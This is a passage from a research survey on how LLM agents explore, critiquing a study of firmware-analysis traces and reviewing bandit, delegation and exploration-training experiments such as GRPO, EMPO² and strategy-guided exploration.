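| --- | --- | --- |
| Remember untried options | A queue | Any mention of them still in the history |
| Choose the next option | A scoring rule | The model's token probabilities |
| Drop an option | A rule that deletes it | The model stops pursuing it, with or without giving a reason |
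| Go back | A stack of earlier positions | The model writes a command that returns to an earlier place |

Li and colleagues call the agent's kind of control implicit. The boundary between implicit and explicit control isn't sharp, because a model can write itself a list of leads and work through it. But nothing forces the model to follow the list, and the list is lost if it drops out of the history. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes training a model on records of a search algorithm, so that the model writes out the search itself without an outside program in charge.

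*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) argues that reasoning models mostly wander, missing some candidate solutions and trying others repeatedly, and that their success falls exponentially as problems get harder. For example, a model that makes the right choice 90% of the time would have a 35% chance of making ten right choices in a row and a 0.5% chance of making fifty. Li and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about agents, describing a "coordinated system with predictable structural relationships" made up of four recurring patterns.

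### The runs and the four patterns

Li and colleagues had four models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0) each search 521 firmware programs for security flaws, which produced 2,084 runs. The main analysis used one run per program. These runs had a median of 160 steps (turns) each and 99,563 in total.

Software then looked for the patterns by matching phrases and key terms in the reasoning text:

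- **Early pruning** means that the agent drops candidate paths and doesn't return to them. The software looks for text that mentions several paths, followed by a phrase that dismisses something. The run has to continue for at least 20 more steps without an announced return.
- **Path lock-in** means that the agent stays on one path. The text has to announce a choice, and at least five steps, over a span of ten or more, have to share key terms such as function names or memory addresses.
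- **Targeted backtracking** means that the agent returns to a path it had put aside. The text has to mention several candidates and then, at least one step later, use a phrase about going back to one of them.
- **Knowledge-guided prioritisation** means that the agent ranks paths using what it knows about similar programs. A single step counts if its text combines, for example, a comparison to a known kind of flaw with a decision about where to look.

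In one run, the agent saw that the main function made several calls to a function that runs system commands. It described that function as dangerous and tried to find out whether outside input could reach it. It spent many steps on this path, even when some observations made this look less likely. Li and colleagues use this episode to illustrate both prioritisation and lock-in, so one decision can count towards two patterns.

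| Pattern | Runs containing it | Instances | Average per run | Share in first tenth of run | Share in last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early pruning | 83.5% | 3,339 | 6.4 | 9% | 6% |
| Path lock-in | 97.6% | 9,654 | 18.5 | 24% | 6% |
| Targeted backtracking | 93.8% | 995 | 1.9 | 1% | 47% |
| Knowledge-guided prioritisation | 97.6% | 14,083 | 27.0 | 8% | 13% |

Lock-in is most common at the start, pruning peaks slightly after the middle, and backtracking comes mostly at the end. Prioritisation occurs throughout. Backtracking appears in nearly every run, but only about twice per run and never more than five times. Li and colleagues conclude that backtracking is a limited means of recovery.

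These percentages probably overstate how common the patterns are in ordinary runs. When choosing among the four runs for each program, Li and colleagues favoured complete, long ones, and longer runs give every pattern more chances to appear. The averages per run are also hard to compare with each other, because a prioritisation is a single step while a lock-in is a stretch of work. Prioritisation has the highest count partly because the software can record it at every step.

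### Findings that follow from the rules

Li and colleagues report that agents rarely return to pruned paths, but their rule for recording prunings would produce this result almost regardless of what the agents did. When an agent writes that it is returning to a pruned path, the software deletes that pruning from its records, so only prunings without an announced return remain. The software also reads only the reasoning text, not the commands, so it would miss an agent reopening a dismissed function without saying so.

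The software also doesn't check whether the agent dismissed one of the paths it had listed. It matches each dismissive phrase to the most recent list of candidates that doesn't already have one. If an agent lists three functions and later decides to skip an unrelated text string, the software can count this as pruning the functions.

The lock-in rule is loose in a different way. It doesn't require agents to ignore alternatives or play down contrary evidence, although the description of the pattern emphasises both and the software counts signs of them. Any sustained work on one function can qualify. Lock-ins average 8.9 steps, so they add up to about 86,000 steps, compared with 99,563 in all the runs. (The average is below the rule's ten-step minimum, perhaps because the two figures count steps differently.) Unless the lock-ins overlap heavily, agents were "locked in" most of the time, which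 makes the label less informative.

The rules also explain part of the timing. An agent can return to a path only after mentioning it, so backtracking will tend to come later than the other patterns. As published, the procedure also seems to overwrite the time of a return if the agent later returns to the same path. An agent that returned to one function at steps 40, 90 and 150 would be counted as backtracking only once, at step 150. This could help explain both the low count and the concentration at the end. Pruning is biased towards earlier steps because its rule excludes the last 20 steps, which is more than a tenth of any run shorter than 200 steps.

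The early peak in lock-in is harder to attribute to the ten-step requirement. Most lock-ins are short, so the requirement should remove only those that start very near the end. Agents probably do often commit to a path early in these runs, although about three quarters of lock-ins start after the first tenth of a run.

Li and colleagues also measured features such as length and backtracking for each pattern, and present these measurements as independent support for the four categories. Some of them aren't independent:

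- Every instance of backtracking contains exactly one backtrack, because the researchers set the number to 1 by definition.
- Prioritisations have a "highly stable" length of about six steps. But the rule records only a single step, so the length almost certainly comes from a fixed window that the measuring software put around it.
- Pruning involves the most types of command, but its segments are also the longest, with 17.5 commands on average compared with 5.0 for prioritisation. A longer segment has room for more types.

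They also rate prioritisation high and pruning low on exploration, based on a "branching factor" B = 1 + 1.5r, where r is the share of decisions where the text mentions several alternatives. The average B is 1.063 for prioritisation and 1.035 for pruning, so r is only about 4% and 2%. The more interesting result may be that the agents rarely mentioned several alternatives, at least in words the software recognised.

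### The order of the patterns

To study how one pattern leads to another, Li and colleagues merged neighbouring instances with the same label into blocks and counted the switches between blocks:

| Switch | Count | Share of switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock-in to pruning | 1,947 | 40.0% |
| Pruning to lock-in | 1,918 | 39.4% |
| Backtracking to prioritisation | 492 | 10.1% |
| Prioritisation to lock-in | 467 | 9.6% |
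| Prioritisation to pruning | 40 | 0.8% |
| Backtracking to lock-in | 1 | 0.0% |

They conclude that lock-in and pruning form a loop at the centre of the agents' reasoning, and that backtracking usually leads to prioritisation.

However, these counts can't describe the patterns in the order they happened. The counts include no switches into backtracking, so a run could backtrack only at the very start of its sequence. Every switch into prioritisation comes from backtracking, so each run could have only one block of prioritisation, before any lock-in or pruning. But the timing data show prioritisation throughout the runs and almost half of the backtracking in the last tenth of a run.

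This explains how 14,083 prioritisations could produce only 492 switches into that pattern. The merging must have combined all of a run's prioritisations, 27 on average, into one block. If they had stayed in their true positions, lock-ins and prunings would have separated many of them.

The published procedures suggest how this could have happened. The records for pruning and lock-in store their positions in a field named `start_step`, while those for backtracking and prioritisation use other field names. If a script sorted all the records by `start_step` and treated missing values as zero, backtracking and prioritisation would move to the front of every run. That would give the order in the table, but this is a guess, and another error could have the same effect.

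The loop between lock-in and pruning then follows automatically. The other two patterns come at the front, so only these two labels remain, and they have to alternate once neighbouring repeats are merged. Coin tosses would also alternate after merging, since heads, heads, tails, heads becomes heads, tails, heads.

The number of switches could still be informative if it differed from chance. A run with both patterns has roughly 19 lock-ins and 7.7 prunings. If they came in random order, the expected number of switches between them would be

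2 × 19 × 7.7 / (19 + 7.7) ≈ 11

The 435 runs with any pruning actually averaged about 9 switches each (3,865 in total). The estimate of 11 is somewhat too high because it uses average counts, although the counts differ between runs. Lock-in and pruning therefore seem to alternate about as often as they would by chance, or slightly less.

### A correlation between shares

Li and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.845 between lock-in and prioritisation and conclude that the two complement each other. They calculated it from "normalized" counts. These appear to be shares of each run's total, because prioritisation averages 0.377 in runs with above-median lock-in and 0.566 in the others, and the midpoint, 0.47, is close to prioritisation's 50% share of all instances.

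Shares of a total tend to move in opposite directions even if the underlying counts are unrelated. Suppose two runs contain only lock-ins and prioritisations. Each has 20 lock-ins, but one has 10 prioritisations and the other has 40. The share of lock-in falls from 67% to 33% although the agent locked in just as often. With only two patterns, the correlation between their shares would always be −1. Lock-in and prioritisation together make up about 85% of all instances, so a strong negative correlation between their shares is unsurprising. Correlating the raw counts, adjusted for run length, would be a better test.

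### Baselines the study would need

Researchers could also compare the other findings with random order by shuffling the steps in each run and applying the same rules again. The count of prioritisations would stay the same, because its rule is applied to each step separately. If the counts of pruning and lock-in barely changed either, the rules would be detecting common phrases more than organised exploration.

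A human comparison would help to show which patterns are specific to language models. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well experts and models analyse programs that use encryption. The three experts scored 92.19 out of 100, and GPT-5.4, the best model tested, scored 64.03. However, the experts worked on only the 48 hardest programs, while the models attempted all 432. The comparison also doesn't cover the order in which people and models explored.

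The firmware study also doesn't test whether the patterns help. Agents reported at least one flaw in 198 of the 521 runs, so Li and colleagues could have compared those runs with the rest. They chose not to treat the patterns as predictors of success, arguing that results also depend on the program and the difficulty of its flaws. This is a fair reason not to draw causal conclusions, but it means that terms such as "recovery" for backtracking describe an assumed purpose, since a return to an earlier path might lead nowhere.

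Better detection of dismissed leads would also be valuable. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, argue that important patterns in traces are "not reducible to keyword matching". In their system, some language models read a sample of traces and propose patterns, and others test each proposal against every trace. This can recognise a dismissed lead without relying on a particular phrase, though the models can make mistakes too. A smaller study, *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), hand-coded the relationships between thoughts, actions and results in 120 software-repair runs. Hand-coding a few hundred steps from the firmware runs would show how often the phrase rules are right.

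### What could cause the patterns

Li and colleagues attribute the patterns to how language models work. A model can't track every candidate path, so it prunes some. Its next step depends heavily on the text already in its history, so it stays on the path it has chosen. It backtracks when a path fails and uses knowledge from training to decide which paths look promising.

The traces are consistent with this account but can't establish it, because the study didn't vary the size of the context window, the contents of the history or the model's knowledge. Simpler explanations are also possible. An analyst with a perfect memory would still drop unlikely leads to save time. Following one piece of data through a program can take ten steps, so it may be sensible to stay with a function that long.

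The idea that agents use prior knowledge to choose what to investigate has the most direct support, because they write down reasons such as a function's resemblance to known dangerous ones. But as the file-lock experiments showed, we can't tell from a written reason whether it determined the command. Researchers could test the role of prior knowledge by replacing function names with meaningless labels and seeing whether the agent still investigates the same functions first. They could test the effect of earlier context by deleting the agent's announcement of a choice from the history and checking whether the agent stays on that path.

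*Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) varied the model, codebase, type of question and prompt for an agent that read code to answer questions. The main experiment used four models and six codebases, with one run for each combination of conditions, or 384 runs in total. Some prompts told the agent to work within 12 turns and repeatedly reminded it to finish. Others told it to treat what it already knew about the code as only a weak hint.

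With the turn budget, all four models took fewer turns, read fewer lines and opened fewer files. In one codebase, the agents also concentrated more on some of the files they still read. Tight resources can therefore narrow exploration, as the capacity explanation predicts. But the reminders told the agents to finish, so they may have explored less because they were following the prompt. The experiment also doesn't test whether an agent drops options because it can't keep track of them.

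Telling the agent to rely less on prior knowledge hardly changed where it looked. Prior knowledge may not have mattered much for navigation, or the models may have been unable to set it aside. Other language models rated, from 0 to 1, how well evidence from the code supported each action, and their ratings favour the second explanation. Requests for an overview of a file scored 0.464, while commands that followed links within the code scored 0.827. The agent seems to have used prior knowledge more when choosing which files to survey, which is consistent with prioritisation.

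Zhuo and Liu also found that an agent could visit files in a very different order under two prompts that led to similar amounts of activity. A single run per program, as in the firmware study, may therefore not represent how a model usually explores that program. Averages over hundreds of programs are less affected.

Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed logs of 14.44 million web-search requests from outside agents. On average, 54% of the new terms in an agent's queries had already appeared in documents returned earlier in the session. This fits the idea that observations shape the next command, but some overlap would occur anyway because the queries and documents share a topic. The logs don't include the models' reasoning, so they can't show why an agent chose a term.

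### Software repair

No study of software repair uses the same four patterns, but several measure related behaviour. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 64,380 attempts to fix reported bugs by 126 combinations of a model and a framework (the runtime with its tools, prompts and workflow). They sorted actions into categories such as exploring, editing and testing, then compared successful and failed attempts within each combination.

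One study found no standard order of exploration. In one group of 25 combinations, 96% of exploration typically came in the first quarter of a run. In another group of 24, only 18% did, and exploration continued throughout. Some of the frameworks also impose an order. Agentless, for example, follows a fixed procedure, narrowing the search from file to function to line before writing a fix, so its model doesn't make every decision.

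Repetition was more consistently associated with failure. In 113 of the 119 combinations with enough data, successful runs repeated earlier sequences of actions less than failed runs did, while three showed the opposite. Successful runs also had less "backtracking" in 102 combinations and more in eight, but Ma and colleagues use this word for rapid alternation between kinds of action, such as edit, test, edit, test. The result therefore doesn't count against returning to a lead that the agent had put aside.

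Repetition may also be a sign of a hard bug rather than a cause of failure. Failed runs were longer in 111 of the 119 combinations, and longer runs have more opportunities to repeat a sequence. The share of actions spent exploring was much less consistently related to the outcome. A higher share was associated with failure in 61 combinations and with success in 44.

The link between repetition and failure seemed to depend more on the framework than on the model. Frameworks accounted for 51% of the variation in the strength of that link, and model families accounted for 20%. These figures exaggerate the gap because there were 43 frameworks and only six model families. Even when framework labels were shuffled randomly, they accounted for about 33% of the variation on average across the features that Ma and colleagues tested. Still, the result suggests that patterns found in one agent setup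 may not appear in another. This may limit how widely Li and colleagues' findings apply, since they used the same tools and opening instruction throughout.

*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes behaviour closer to lock-in. It draws 3,973 repair runs as graphs in which an action repeated with the same arguments becomes a single point, a method introduced in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025). On difficult tasks, agents often kept searching for the faulty code or rerunning checks without moving on to a new phase. These loops are easier to interpret as unproductive than the firmware lock-ins because the graphs show repeated actions, not just repeated words.

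### Web and desktop tasks

Returning to an earlier state has a different relationship with success in other kinds of work. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) represents runs as paths through a set of states and counts loops back to earlier ones. The average number of loops per run was:

| Dataset | Kind of task | Successful runs | Failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 25.3 | 54.8 |
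| SWE-smith | Coding | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| WebArena | Websites | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| GUI-Odyssey | Apps | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| AgentNet | Apps | 28.1 | 21.0 |

Failed coding runs looped more than successful ones, but failed runs on websites and apps looped less. Run length may explain part of this, because the table gives raw counts that are not adjusted for it. A web agent that gives up early has little time to loop, while a coding agent that can't fix a bug may keep trying until it reaches a limit.

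In a sample of 5,000 desktop software runs in the *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026), 35.8% had no cycles, meaning the agent never returned to an earlier screen, and 56.7% had between one and five. This looks like less backtracking than in the firmware runs, but the tasks were much shorter, with a median of 19 actions. The measures also differ, since switching back to a spreadsheet to enter a number counts as a cycle even if the agent is following its plan.

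Web searches are often too short for the firmware patterns to appear. Ning and colleagues found that more than 90% of sessions with several queries had ten steps or fewer, so few could meet the ten-step requirement for lock-in and almost none could meet the 20-step requirement for pruning. They also found that agents looking up facts repeated themselves more as a session went on, while agents working on questions that needed reasoning kept exploring more broadly. In longer web research, *RE-TRAC* (2026) reports that most failed runs contained branches the model had planned to explore but forgot, which can look much like pruned branches to an observer.

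*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares failed web runs with successful ones and finds the first decision at which they differ. When an agent committed to an answer too early, it had usually skipped a closer look at the current page or a visit to another one. A similar comparison for firmware would help to separate useful pruning from harmful pruning. It would need several runs on the same program, some that found the flaw and some that didn't. Li and colleagues generated four runs for every program, so they may already have the data.

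## Whether agents explore enough, and what training changes

The firmware agents often committed to a path early. Nobody knows where the paths they dropped would have led, so we can't tell from their traces whether they should have kept looking. Researchers avoid this problem by using simple choice games, where they set the payoffs and can calculate how much an agent loses by choosing poorly.

### A rule for trying less familiar options

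The standard game is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed average payoff that the agent doesn't know. It can exploit, by choosing the option with the best results so far, or explore, by trying another option to learn more about it. Its regret is the expected payoff it loses by not choosing the best option every time.

A greedy agent always chooses the option with the highest average so far. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for options the agent has rarely tried:

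score = mean + c × √(ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of tries so far, n is the number of tries of this option, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1 and t = 12, two options might score as follows:

| Option | Tries | Mean payoff | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.61 |

A greedy agent picks A, while an agent that follows UCB picks B. If each reward is either 1 or 0, and B's next two tries both give 0, B's score falls to 1.26 and then to 1.06. A's score is 1.11 by then, so the UCB agent returns to A. It will eventually try B again, because B's bonus slowly grows while the agent chooses A.

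Greedy agents can get permanently stuck on the worse option. Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, and a greedy agent tries each once. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that A fails and B succeeds. A's average is then 0 and B's stays above 0, so the agent never tries A again.

UCB is simpler than a full value-of-information calculation, but it ignores how many choices remain and what resources each try uses. It can therefore explore too much when tasks are short or tries are resource-intensive.

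### Knowing the rule without following it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2, Google's open models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on this game. The options were coloured buttons with noisy payoffs, and each game lasted 50 presses. When the models reasoned in writing before each press, the smallest tried 40% of ten buttons on average and the two larger models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried 45%. The models rarely tried anything new after the first ten presses.

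The smallest model also tended to copy whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards. This resembles the self-delusion error, in which a model treats its own past choices as evidence. The 27B model mostly avoided this copying but remained greedy.

To separate knowing from doing, the researchers had the 27B model write out the UCB rule, calculate every button's score and then act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, which happened 87% of the time. Even with correct reasoning, the model took the greedy action in 58% of cases and the optimal one in only 21%. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

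"Greedy" has an unusual meaning in this test. Schmied and colleagues called a press optimal if the button had the highest UCB score of all, and greedy if it had the highest UCB score among the buttons the model had already tried. The two can differ only when the top button is one the model has never pressed, so the gap comes largely from the model's failure to press new buttons. When the 27B model had to try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, which supports this explanation.

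Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller models with reinforcement learning, using the models' own reasoning and the payoffs they earned, and regret fell for both. With ten buttons, the 2B model now tried about 50% of them, and an extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised this to 70%. Training the model to imitate records of UCB's choices brought its regret close to UCB's, whether or not the records included the calculations, so even a small model that explores poorly by default can learn to explore well in this game.

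### Settling on a partner too soon

Agents can make the same mistake when they choose whom to ask for help. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to send each of 50 sums to one of two simulated partners. Partner A was right 60% of the time and partner B 50%. Before each choice, the prompt listed each partner's record and reminded the agent that a partner with few attempts might be underexplored.

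UCB mostly chose A and occasionally checked B. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 instead tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds and give it nearly all the work. In many runs, they chose the worse partner. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others. Qwen often stayed with A even when the researchers lowered A's accuracy to 10%.

Choi and colleagues then tested whether help with the calculation would improve Qwen's choices. They set the partners' accuracies to 60% and 40% and counted how often the agent mostly chose the worse partner in the last ten rounds:

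| Help given to Qwen | Runs that ended on the worse partner |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the usual prompt | 50% |
| The UCB formula | 23.3% |
| UCB scores from a calculator | 0% |

An agent that chose between the two partners at random and never switched would also end on the worse one in 50% of runs. With the calculator, Qwen did about as well as UCB.

Qwen seems to have struggled mainly with the calculation, whereas Gemma usually calculated correctly but then did not act on the answer. The number of options may explain the difference. Gemma's errors involved buttons it had never tried, while an agent choosing between two partners soon has some experience of both. This is only a guess, because the models also differ.

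The problem also appeared with real partners. In a test where four models could consult one another on graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 chose Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, in 294 of 297 interactions.

### A hundred steps without a task

Tool environments are harder to explore because the agent has to discover what its options are. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in three text games and gave them up to 100 steps to learn what they could, with no task to complete. The games were ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct tests; ScienceWorld, where agents run simple experiments; and TextCraft, where they make items from hidden recipes.

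For each game, a program listed checkpoints, such as rooms to visit, objects to examine and actions that work on them. Coverage was the share of these checkpoints that the agent reached. The agent then wrote a summary of what it had learned, and a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, used the summary to attempt a task. Averaged over the three games, the results were:

| Explorer | Coverage | Change in task success, in percentage points |
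| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Shallow exploration made the later task slightly harder, while thorough exploration helped. The experiment didn't vary coverage and writing ability separately, so part of Claude's advantage may come from writing better summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 is a year old, so poor exploration by small open models is weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

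Training on tasks lowered coverage for both Qwen models. In one example, the trained model typed "done" after its first look at a bedroom. But this test gives the agent no goal, and a model that has learned to act only toward a goal may stop. It might still explore when a task requires it.

Ye and colleagues next trained the Qwen models with coverage itself as a reward. The combined version used five task runs for every exploration run. They tested each model both with and without a chance to explore before the task:

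| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, straight to task | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, straight to task | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on tasks. Adding exploration training raised success by another 2.5 to 3.3 points, and exploring before the task then added just over 2 points more. Exploration training alone improved task success considerably, probably because the models learned how commands work in these games.

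The combined training also changed how agents failed. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from 0% to 20.1%. One agent with only task training had to cool a mug in a fridge. It ended its run by issuing the same cooling command five times without first going to the fridge, although the game returned "Nothing happens" each time. An agent with both kinds of training, which had explored beforehand, finished the same task in seven steps.

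### What agents learn while doing tasks

An agent usually has to learn about its environment while it works. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Task2Quiz, a test in which agents attempt tasks in a text game and then answer questions about the game's world. The tasks lead the agent to as many rooms and objects as possible. The questions cover where things are, how rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and hidden properties such as whether a box is locked.

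| Model, with its full history | Tasks completed | Quiz score | Score on object locations | Score on hidden properties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% | 62.5% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% | 62.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% | 63.4% | 43.7% |

Qwen3-32B completed about half as many tasks as GPT-5.1 but scored higher on the quiz. This may not mean that it understood the games better. A question counts as unanswerable if the agent never had a chance to see the evidence for the answer, so an agent that saw less could score well by saying it didn't know.

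Liu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that too little exploration is the main bottleneck, because scores were lowest for properties that the agent can discover only by trying something, such as opening a box. But the answer key adjusts for what the agent saw, so a low score could mean that the agent forgot what happened when it tried to open a box, or that it guessed about a box it never touched. The share of questions that each agent left unanswerable would measure its exploration more directly.

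### Training on whole runs

Developers often train agents with a single reward at the end of each run, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let θ stand for the model's weights and R for this reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward over runs:

J(θ) = average of R(run)

To improve the weights, the training program needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the average fastest. A standard result gives it as

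∇J(θ) = average of [R(run) × ∇ log P(run)]

As the comparison with chain-of-thought prompting showed, the probability of a run is a product of the model's factors and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(run) = Σₜ log P(rₜ, aₜ | hₜ) + Σₜ log E(oₜ | s, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ)

The environment's factors don't depend on the model's weights, so their gradient is zero. Only the model's own reasoning and commands remain:

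∇J(θ) = average of [R(run) × Σₜ ∇ log P(rₜ, aₜ | hₜ)]

*From Experience to Strategy* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for a tool-using agent, but replaces the raw reward with an estimate of how much better an action was than expected.

This is why developers exclude observation tokens from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A saved run is one long text, so the training program has to skip the parts that came from tools. Otherwise it would also teach the model to write text that looks like tool output. In the date-parser example, the program would train on the command to read `dates.py` but not on the file's contents. The contents still affect training, because the model reads them before writing its next command.

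A reward at the end doesn't show which commands deserve credit for it. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt i then receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Every command in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Suppose the successful attempt opened three irrelevant files before fixing the date parser, while a failed attempt opened the right file at once but made a typo in the fix. Training would encourage opening the irrelevant files and discourage opening the right one.

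These errors tend to cancel over many attempts, because irrelevant commands also appear in failures. Longer runs generally need more attempts because they contain more commands. GiGPO assigns credit more precisely by comparing what different attempts did in similar situations. On the WebShop shopping site, it achieved a success rate of up to 75.2%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO.

If all four attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero, so GRPO provides no training signal for solving it. Someone has to get the agent to try a different approach before training can reinforce that approach.

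### Notes from earlier attempts

*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem. An agent in ScienceWorld had to turn on a red light bulb that was in another room. It kept trying to focus on the bulb from where it stood, failed, and did the same on later attempts, with only a low score that gave no indication it should look elsewhere.

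In the EMPO² method, the model writes a short tip after each attempt, for example that it searched the kitchen and bathroom without finding a green wire. The prompts for some later attempts include relevant tips. The training program sometimes removes the tips and trains the model to take the same successful actions without them, so it doesn't need them after training. The model also earns a bonus of 1/n for reaching a situation, where n is the number of similar situations it has seen before. As with UCB, the bonus shrinks as the situation becomes familiar.

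With Qwen2.5-7B, the average ScienceWorld score was 75.9, compared with 33.2 for GRPO, on a scale from −100 to 100. The gain of about 43 points is large, though the 128.6% improvement the paper reports means little because the scale includes negative numbers. On one electricity task, the score rose from 15.1 to 94.3.

On WebShop, the gain was smaller, with EMPO² raising success from GRPO's 66.1% to 76.9%. GiGPO reached 75.2% without tips, and the margins of error are about 4 points, so the results don't show that EMPO² is better than GiGPO there. The bulb example suggests that the gains differ because finding a missing object requires a new idea, while a shopping agent may benefit about as much from more precise credit for its actions as from new ideas.

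### Varying the plan instead of the action

Developers can also encourage exploration by sampling at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, but random changes to a command often have no useful effect. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that had to save a note as a `.txt` file. The correct step was to open a menu of file types. In 16 samples, the ordinary agent tapped slightly different spots around the filename and never opened the menu.

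Their method has the model write a short strategy before every action. It samples the strategy at a high temperature and the rest of the output at a lower one, so the agent tries different plans but carries each out fairly carefully. During training, the model also sometimes reads strategies from earlier attempts at the same task and writes a new one that fixes their faults or builds on their success. In the phone example, the 16 samples included taps on several parts of the screen, and one tap opened the menu.

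Szot and colleagues trained small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for four kinds of work. Success on tasks outside the training set was:

| Kind of task | Before training | GRPO | Strategy-guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone apps | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household tasks | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Calling app functions | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

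The GRPO agents also wrote a strategy before each action, so the gains came from how the method varied and revised strategies. The test sets for phone apps and app functions had only 30 and 57 tasks, so the exact gains there are uncertain, but the method improved results in all four environments.

The coding results also address whether training can teach a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Before training, the model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best other training method reached a 64% success rate, below that 69%. Szot and colleagues' method reached 73%, so the model must have learned to solve some problems that it had failed 2,048 times. However, the method depends on the model's ability to think of useful strategies, and it barely helped a model with 600 million parameters. Writing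 a strategy before every action also makes the trained model slower and more expensive to run.

### When little exploration makes sense

One objection to much of this research is that agents often have good reason not to explore. Each step takes time and money, many agents can make only a limited number of tool calls, and exploring a familiar task may reveal little. In ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B completed 94.4% of tasks after ordinary task training, but 93.2% when it explored first.

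Even an agent trained to explore gained little from exploring there. Its success rate rose from 96.9% to 98.5%, or about one more success in every 62 tasks. If exploring takes around 50 steps, as it did in one example run, each additional success requires roughly 3,000 extra steps. These extra steps would be easier to justify if the agent could explore once and use what it learned for many tasks in the same place.

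The number of remaining choices matters too. Suppose an agent has a method that works 60% of the time. A new method has a 20% chance of being better, with a success rate of 90%, and an 80% chance of being worse, with a success rate of 30%. If one try is enough to tell which, it costs

0.6 − (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 successes

on average. Each later use gains 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.06 successes on average, because the agent switches only if the new method is better. Trying it therefore pays only if the agent will face the same choice more than three more times.

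The button game shows the same effect. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB, which uses its first 20 presses to try every button. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short game, but real agents also have limited steps.

But the reply doesn't justify repeating a command that has just failed, or how the agents behaved when delegating. Those agents often stayed with the worse partner, even though they had 50 rounds, only two partners to choose from and no extra charge for trying the other one.

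Familiarity can also mislead an agent, because one that has learned to skip exploration in familiar places may not notice when they have changed. When Ye and colleagues moved objects in ALFWorld, changed what some actions required or added distracting objects, the agent with only task training did much worse. The performance of the agent with exploration training dropped less, especially when it explored first. A better test of whether agents explore enough would vary both the penalty for each step and the familiarity of the environment, then check whether agents adjust how much they explore.

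## Limits on context, tokens and tool calls

An agent can adjust its exploration to its remaining resources only if it knows roughly how much it has left. By default it has little information about this, because the history contains the agent's commands but usually not the resources they used or the limits that apply.

| Resource | What uses it up | What the model can tell without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
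| Context window | Everything in the current prompt | Roughly how long the text is, but no exact count |
| Tokens processed | Every call, because each one rereads the history | Almost nothing |
| Tool calls | Every command | The calls still in its history, but not the cap |
| Time | Writing text and waiting for tools | Only what timestamps in tool output reveal |
| Money | Tokens, tool fees and anything the agent buys | Only prices that appear in the task or in tool output |

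The runtime can measure most of these exactly and add the figures to the prompt, but it doesn't have to.

### What rereading the history costs

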